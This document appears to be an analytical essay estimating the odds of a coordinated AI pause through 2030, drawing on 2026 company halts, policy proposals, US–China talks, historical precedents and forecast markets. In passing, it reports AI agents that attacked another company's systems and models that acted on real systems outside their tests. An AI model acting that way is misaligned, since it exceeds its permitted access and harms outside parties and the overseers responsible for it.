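In both cases, a failure inside OpenAI or a warning from its own tests triggered the halt, and no rival is known to have joined. Like the flu researchers of 2012, the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume, but it did so much sooner. The two main halts lasted 25 days in total, about an eighth as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium. If the nearest Chinese company was still about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, even a complete stop of 25 days would have used up only about a seventh of that lead. American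 rivals were much closer, so OpenAI had more to fear from them.

Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have checked either halt while it was happening. OpenAI announced the August pause after some of the work had restarted. It announced the September halt five days after it began, and did not announce the resumption until 23 October, three weeks after work resumed. In August it said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. Two rivals who wanted to pause together would need a better way to check each other's compliance, which Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide.

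刘 reports that some readers suspected the August halt was marketing or a way to explain away disappointing training runs. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, which disappointed some investors, while its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. This financial pressure gave the company reasons to exaggerate its models' powers, but also strong reasons not to delay them. The July attack was real and the new safeguards are expensive, so the stated motive probably explains most of the decision.

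### Anthropic's freeze and its later delay

Anthropic had similar problems. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had acted on real systems outside the tests. According to 千龙网, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze part of its reinforcement learning and suspended nonessential training.

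Two of the leading developers therefore probably had some training on hold at the same time. The halts do not appear to have been coordinated, since each company was responding to its own failures and neither is known to have made its halt conditional on the other's.

On 30 November Anthropic announced the delay of at least six weeks. The same day, Amodei published the second part of his essay, which outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He described the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards following these principles. Anthropic was therefore acting on a general argument about risk more than responding to a particular accident. If the six weeks run from the announcement, the delay will last until at least 11 January 2027.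 By early December, no rival had publicly promised to match it.

Amodei's theory is that others might follow because of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which talented people choose to work at a company because it adopted a responsible practice, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. There is some support for the theory in the case of embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them in September and has since begun working with them, and an accord between the White House and six technology companies that month encouraged similar steps.

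But an evaluator costs a company much less than a delay does, and rivals can profit from a delay without pausing their own work. The United States kept testing nuclear weapons after Gorbachev set an example by halting Soviet tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but argues that by racing to stay ahead it also encourages others to race.

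Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, objects that a domestic slowdown is far too small because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Like Barnett and Scher, he would have the United States pause first and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could do so safely.

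### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on these limits. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

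This resembles the standing rules that Carlsmith prefers to a single pause. A company that reached a threshold without adequate safeguards would have to stop there, as would any rival that had accepted the same rule. The proposal could therefore produce a coordinated pause, even if no one called it that.

Whether OpenAI's proposal would ever pause development depends on who sets the thresholds and how strictly. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a developer would still need to know which score corresponds to a dangerous ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh, since OpenAI offered the text as a starting point for shared standards, but limits that can always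 be raised do not stop development by themselves.

On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each described an agreement they would like, in fairly similar terms. Both want progress to depend on proof of safety. Their differences look small enough to negotiate, although Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is presumably the main obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

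### Washington's resistance

The Trump administration has preferred to let AI companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 it published an executive order on superintelligence, and the leaders of six major technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

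Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that reading, the accord works against a pause. But it also shows that the government can get leading developers to sign a common text within weeks of a public alarm. A different administration, or this one after a worse accident, could use the same process to agree on limits.

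In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) points out that AI legislation would still need Trump's signature.

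The act would impose only a unilateral pause. Restricting recursive self-improvement is a narrower measure with better prospects. Casar said in November that banning it was a priority for the next Congress, and Amodei's proposed law includes a speed limit for the same purpose. A ban is stricter than a speed limit, but few other restrictions on frontier development have the support of both a sponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill and the head of a leading developer.

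### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not discussed a pause in public. After President Xi's state visit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel is a modest step, but the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the same year they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

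By the start of October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite the progress at the summit, according to The Star (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Either phrase could cover a ban on a few military uses or a limit on superintelligence.

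Even American supporters of coordination want to keep China behind. Amodei's plan for global cooperation includes maintaining export controls on chips, and he supports three bills that Mowshowitz presents as ways to restrain China. His reason is that a longer American lead gives American companies more time to slow down safely. But these terms would strengthen any Chinese suspicion that a pause was another Baruch Plan, so the United States might have to decide whether it was willing to relax chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint.

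### The cryptography request

In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government that they had found weaknesses in existing cryptography. Few requests in the history of AI come as close to a coordinated halt, because one authority asked two leading developers to stop the same work at the same time.

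The companies responded on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, much as Leo Szilard asked fission researchers to do in 1939, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

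The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If she is right, a pause by two companies would mostly have delayed the defenders. This objection applies to any pause that leaves out capable rivals, but it is especially strong here because people also use the research to find and repair weak codes.

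The request was also far narrower than a coordinated AI pause, because both companies could have accepted it in full and kept training larger models. But their reply shows that two fierce competitors can quickly agree on a position when they are handling dangerous results and a security agency is involved.

### Was any of this a coordinated pause?

None of these events was a coordinated AI pause. The table checks each one against the parts of the definition.

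| Event | Leading developers or states involved | Agreement between them? | Limit on frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | None | No | No |
| Employees' statement (July 2026) | Staff of several companies, as individuals | On a request to the government | No |
| OpenAI's halts (August and September 2026) | One | No | Yes, on part of its training |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Several companies and one state | Yes | No |
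| US–China talks (September and November 2026) | Two states | On a dialogue and vague principles | No |
| Anthropic's delay (November 2026) | One | No | Modest, for at least six weeks |
| Cryptography request (December 2026) | Two companies and one state | On restricting access to findings | No |

AI companies have individually accepted limits, but they have not yet included one in the agreements they have signed together. The obstacles are partly legal and partly commercial. A company can end its own halt whenever it likes, as OpenAI did twice. Under an agreement, it would also need a rival to accept that the halt could end, and the rival might benefit from delaying.

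A weak version of a coordinated pause could still happen quickly, because it would take only two public promises. If OpenAI announced in December that it would match Anthropic's six-week delay and put off a frontier training run, two leading developers would be limiting their work together for a set time. The main dispute would be whether the limit was strict enough to count as a pause. Such a pause would be a quarter as long as the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

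## What probability of a coordinated AI pause do the precedents support?

The historical record supports a chance of roughly 3% to 15% that the United States and China will begin a joint halt to frontier AI development by the end of 2030 and keep to it for at least six months. The chance that two companies will make brief, matching promises to pause is much higher, close to even. Both figures rest partly on judgement, because simple counts of past halts produce estimates from 5% to 89%, depending on which cases they include.

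### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to estimate a probability from a short record. If k halts occurred in n cases, the rule puts the chance of a halt in the next case at (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding one imaginary case with a halt and one without, so the estimate is never 0% or 100%, even if every case in the record had the same outcome.

The rule assumes that every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before anyone has seen a case. After k successes in n cases, the weight on each rate is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The average rate under those weights is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

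All four of the usual cases led to halts, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. People discuss these cases because a halt happened, so this figure is not credible. The same calculation applied to four lottery winners would give an 83% chance of winning the lottery.

Suppose instead that a historian found ten close parallels to AI without knowing how they turned out, and that none had led to a halt. The rule would give 1/12, or 8%, but the true rate could be much higher. If it were 26%, ten failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05, so the usual 95% standard rules out only rates above roughly 26%.

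### Three reference classes

The sixteen calls for a halt counted earlier are a better starting point than the four famous cases because they include failures. The next table shows the results of applying the rule to all sixteen and to two smaller classes within them. The last column shows the results if, for every remembered call, another failed and was forgotten.

| Reference class | Calls | Full successes | Laplace's rule | With forgotten failures |
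|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious calls for a halt | 16 | 6 | 39% | 21% |
| Calls on rival militaries | 5 | 1 | 29% | 17% |
| Calls to halt a product with large sales | 4 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Rival militaries and large sales together | 0 | 0 | 50% | – |

In the military class, only the call to ban blinding lasers fully succeeded. The commercial class contains DDT, CFCs, genetically modified crops and the 2023 call to pause AI, and only the call against CFCs succeeded. These cases fit the commercial class loosely, because modified crops and AI had barely begun to earn money when campaigners made those calls, and CFC makers had replacement chemicals to sell.

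The bottom row matches AI most closely but is the least useful, because no call in the count combined military rivalry with large sales. Its 50% comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption. Adding the 2023 AI letter would lower it to 33%, but an estimate based on one case isn't much better.

The estimates in the other rows are also fragile. With one success in five cases, Laplace's assumptions give a 95% range of 4% to 64% for the true rate. The estimates also depend on how cases are coded. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests counts as a partial success because it collapsed, but a similar AI halt would certainly count as a coordinated pause. Counting the moratorium as a success raises the military estimate from 29% to 43%.

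Scharre and Lamberth's list of arms control attempts leaves out proposals that governments ignored, so estimating from it repeats the error of estimating from the four famous cases. The list includes seven attempts to restrict testing, development or production. All seven count as successes, so Laplace's rule would give 8/9, or 89%.

None of these rates applies to a set period, and some halts took years. Governments agreed the treaty on CFCs in 1987, thirteen years after scientists first warned about the chemicals. Laplace's rule can account for time if each month counts as a case. After n months without a pause, the chance of another m months without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

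About 44 months have passed since the Future of Life Institute published its letter in 2023, and 49 remain until the end of 2030. The rule therefore gives a 49/94, or 52%, chance of a pause by then. If we count from 1956, when AI became a research field, 70 years have passed, and the chance of a pause in the next four years is 4/75, or about 5%. Counting from 2023 makes more sense, since hardly anyone asked for a pause before then, but that record is so short that the result depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption.

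### An illustrative chain

Another approach is to break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. The illustrative numbers below describe one route to a pause: something alarming happens, the United States agrees to a joint halt, China agrees too, and the halt lasts six months. The halt must begin by the end of 2030. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Final result if only this step changes |
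|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger puts a joint halt before both governments | 40% | 60% | 85% | 5%–11% |
| The United States agrees | 10% | 30% | 50% | 3%–13% |
| China agrees | 30% | 50% | 75% | 5%–11% |
| The halt survives six months | 70% | 85% | 95% | 6%–9% |
| All four steps | 0.8% | 8% | 30% | – |

The middle column gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.85, or 7.7%.

The events of 2026 suggest that a coordinated pause would need a more alarming trigger. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, and both governments talked about AI, but no joint halt followed. More alarming events may be close. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They had brought their forecasts forward mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its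 historical rate. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Faster AI progress makes an event that could trigger a pause more likely, but it leaves governments less time to respond. In 1958, the Soviet Union and the United States took seven months to get from the first Soviet offer to a halt in nuclear testing, and they were negotiating about explosions that everyone understood.

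**American agreement.** The middle figure is only 30% because President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. But his term ends in January 2029, so a different president will be in office for the second half of the period. That president could be more willing to agree, or could inherit a crisis that leaves little choice but to do so.

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China slow AI development together under mutual inspection, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that China might agree because it shares American fears about social disruption and loss of control, and because it is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

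Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that countries facing a shared danger must still agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. He thinks these concessions are the most likely to make the deal fail. If so, terms that make China more likely to agree make the United States less likely to agree, and the high figures for the two countries could not both be correct.

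An earlier scenario relied on pressure instead of concessions. In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the Future of Life Institute asked forecasters and specialists to imagine how a lasting pause might come about. In their scenario, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to collect and fake blackmail material about politicians in several countries. The scandal leads the United States to promote a treaty banning the largest training runs. China resists, then complies to keep its access to AI chips. But in the scenario, China is at least five years behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the real gap at about six months in 2025, which would make China harder to pressure.

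**Survival.** All six dated halts examined earlier lasted longer than six months, so Laplace's rule gives a 7/8 chance, or 88%, that the next one would too. The middle figure is slightly lower because historians have probably forgotten some halts that collapsed quickly. Arms control agreements that governments later abandoned also lasted longer than six months. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, while the START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026.

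The probability of American agreement moves the result most, from 3% to 13%, because it is the most uncertain of the four probabilities. Doubling any one of them would double the result. American politics over four years is harder to predict than whether a signed agreement would survive its first six months.

### Why long chains give low answers

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look improbable. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten steps to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at the cost of human labor. They gave most steps better than even odds, but the product was 0.4%. They admitted that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds".

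The 2023 estimate looks less plausible now. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone doesn't require the cheap robots in the 2023 definition, but the two forecasts are still very far apart.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name two errors that a chain of probabilities can contain, though they think they avoided both. One is to use the overall probability of a step instead of its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the overall chance of agreeing to a halt by 2030 is 18% for the United States and 20% for China. The chain then gives 0.60 × 0.18 × 0.20 × 0.85, or 1.8%, less than a quarter of the earlier result. But if the United States agreed to halt, it would probably be because something frightening had happened. China would have seen it too, so its chance of agreeing would probably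 be higher than 20%.

The other error is to leave out parallel routes to a pause. Two leading developers could pause together without an agreement between states. For illustration, suppose the same 60% chance of a trigger, a 20% chance that the companies agree, a 70% chance that competition law allows it and a 70% chance that they keep to it for six months. Multiplying these gives a 5.9% chance of a six-month pause by this route. The chance of one by either route then ranges from 8%, if the developers would pause only when the governments did, to 14%, if the two pauses never happened together.

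Chains can also give estimates that are too high. The chain for the United States and China has no separate step for verification, although an agreement might fail because neither side will let inspectors into its military data centres. Adding that step with a 70% chance of success would reduce the middle estimate from 7.7% to 5.4%. But this would count the problem twice if the figures for American and Chinese agreement already account for it, as they are meant to here.

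In their chain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that regulation would delay the technology beyond 2043 if it was otherwise on course. They expected frightened publics and national security concerns to make governments act. But the delay could come from many separate national rules rather than a coordinated pause.

### What forecasters and markets have estimated

Most published forecasts ask about something easier or harder than a coordinated pause, and small changes in wording can make a large difference.

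Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024) covered a halt, for safety reasons, to runs above a certain size before 2026. The estimate was 5% in October 2024, with 82 forecasters, and 2.5% in November 2025, with 85. One company would have been enough, so the question was about a unilateral pause. Traders on the play-money site Manifold gave the same event 12% in May 2025. The rules of their market, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, add that "The length of the pause does not matter."

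Metaculus forecasters also gave a 10% chance that three or more frontier developers would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026, four times the estimate for a single company pausing. A joint commitment is closer to a coordinated pause, but the estimate was probably higher because a joint statement could count even if no developer stopped a training run.

A market on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, requires much less. Under Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, bets on a pause win if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model for safety reasons before the start of 2027. The market's probability was 10% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% that month. About two months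 later, OpenAI halted some of its training, which appears to meet Kalshi's terms.

One miss doesn't discredit a market, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But this market was small, and its question was vague. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* reports that people had traded only about $27,000 by February 2026, and quotes a trader who found the question weird because companies routinely delay models over safety concerns.

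Expectations of a pause rose sharply after OpenAI's halts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports that on 10 October 2026 traders on Polymarket, another exchange, put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing its AI training by the end of the month. Anthropic announced a six-week delay on 30 November, a month after that deadline.

Forecasts about governments are also sensitive to wording. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* concerned whether the United States and China would sign such a treaty, while its *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) concerned whether they would be bound by one.

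| Metaculus question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign a treaty | December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |

Some of the difference may come from the seven months between the forecasts, but the questions also have different requirements. Countries sometimes sign a treaty but never ratify it, as with the nuclear test ban. Either kind of AI treaty could also merely monitor development, so these figures are better treated as a generous upper limit on the chance of a pause by treaty. That limit does not apply to a pause by informal promises, which is how the superpowers stopped nuclear testing in 1958.

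Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has much stricter terms. The halt must be binding, have real means of enforcement, and include either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain, or a smaller coalition prepared to coerce everyone else. As of March 2026, traders put the chance of such a halt by the end of 2033 at 23%, though only nine people had traded on the question. That looks too high next to the 30% that Metaculus gave to any kind of US–China treaty by 2035, because it would mean that most such treaties were enforced moratoria.

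The most relevant estimate comes from people who want a deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' notes to an interview recorded in late July 2026, reports that they give their own proposal, Plan A, "or something like it" a 5% to 20% chance. They have thought about the details more than almost anyone else, but they may be too hopeful about their own proposal. Their range also has no 2030 deadline, so it implies a somewhat lower chance of a deal by then.

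None of these forecasts of an international halt accounts for events since September 2026, when the leading companies endorsed a slower pace and OpenAI paused for a second time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. They might still be good at predicting what governments will do, but if they expected weaker AI than arrived, they probably also expected fewer alarming events.

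### The argument from nuclear power

AI Impacts' essay on how societies muddle along gives one of the better arguments for higher odds of a pause. No American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023, though the Atomic Energy Commission had predicted not long before that nuclear power would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Regulators kept adding requirements until new reactors were no longer profitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 about the coming halt might have expected a war, an economic collapse or a police state instead. Nuclear power has supplied about 20% of American electricity since the late 1980s.

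The essay argues that AI could stop in the same undramatic way. Innovation tends to happen in a few places, and when regulation shuts down the work in one of them, it often doesn't move elsewhere. For example, China's experimental molten salt reactor follows an American design from the 1960s. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing one, so rules in the leading country could also hold back other countries.

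This weakens the common claim that only a world government or a global police state could stop AI for long. It also suggests a route missing from the chain, in which the United States restricts frontier training for its own reasons and China then agrees to match it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, now favours this order, according to 80,000 Hours, and expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If the chance of the United States going first were 10%, the chance of China matching it 40% and the chance of the halt surviving six months 85%, this route would add 3.4 percentage points, raising the middle estimate for a US–China pause from about 8% to about 11%.

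Critics of the essay object that AI pays back its costs much faster than nuclear power. A company can train and sell a model within a year and may break even within a few more, whereas a nuclear plant takes many years to build. AI's profits also create supporters for the technology. The essay's author replied in 2023 that governments did not yet expect AI to transform their economies. That reply is weaker now that investors value a single AI developer at over a trillion dollars.

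Another objection is that the essay lists technologies people managed to stop and omits those they failed to stop. The omitted ones tend to be easy to make in secret with few resources, and frontier AI may one day be too.

The nuclear comparison is also limited because power companies could burn coal and gas instead, so they gave up less than AI companies would. The slowdown in the United States was unilateral, while France and China kept building. A similar slowdown in AI would be important, but it would not be a coordinated pause unless another leading state or developer agreed to join.

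The case for lower odds is mostly about time and incentives. A joint halt would need to begin within about four years. If AI research is largely automated by the end of 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, governments may have only a year or so in which a pause could still prevent the outcomes that worry them. Rivals would also have to give up large profits and a possible military advantage, and neither the American president nor Amodei wants a pause.

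For an agreement between the United States and China, the arguments for lower odds are stronger than the arguments for higher odds. Nuclear power is good evidence that a country can restrict a valuable technology without collapsing, but not much evidence about whether rivals will stop together. The arguments are more evenly matched for agreements among American companies, because the companies share a government and several of their leaders already say they want to slow down.

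### Estimates for different kinds of pause

The probability depends more on how a pause is defined than on any single step in the chain. These ranges are judgements that combine the reference classes, the chains and the published forecasts, and each covers pauses that begin by the end of 2030.

| Kind of pause | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two leading developers publicly promise matching limits on training, for any length of time | 30%–60% |
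| Two leading developers stop making more capable frontier models for at least six months | 4%–15% |
| The United States and China stop or sharply limit frontier development for at least six months | 3%–15% |
| At least one of these two six-month pauses | 6%–25% |
| The United States and China keep up such a pause for at least three years | 1%–8% |

The first range is high because the outcome it covers requires so little. OpenAI and Anthropic each limited some of their own training in 2026, and on the same day in November they described agreements they would accept. Competition law and commercial rivalry are the main reasons not to go above 60%. Many people would not call the result a pause. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run, with other research continuing, will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A matching delay by a rival might add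 little to that.

The ranges for a six-month pause between the United States and China are lower than the 17% to 29% that Laplace's rule gives for calls for restraint by rival militaries, because AI is more profitable than anything in that class and the pause would have to happen by a deadline. Someone who thinks profits matter little, or who expects a severe accident that both governments would blame on AI, could reasonably put the probability above 15%. It should be below 3% for anyone who expects the US government to stay opposed after 2029.

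Half of the earlier halts lasted at least three years, so the three-year estimate replaces the 85% in the chain with 50%, which gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 4.5%. At that probability, safety research that can finish in time only if a US–China pause lasts three years is discounted by a factor of more than 20. Research that would also be useful after a six-month pause, or without any pause, should be discounted much less.
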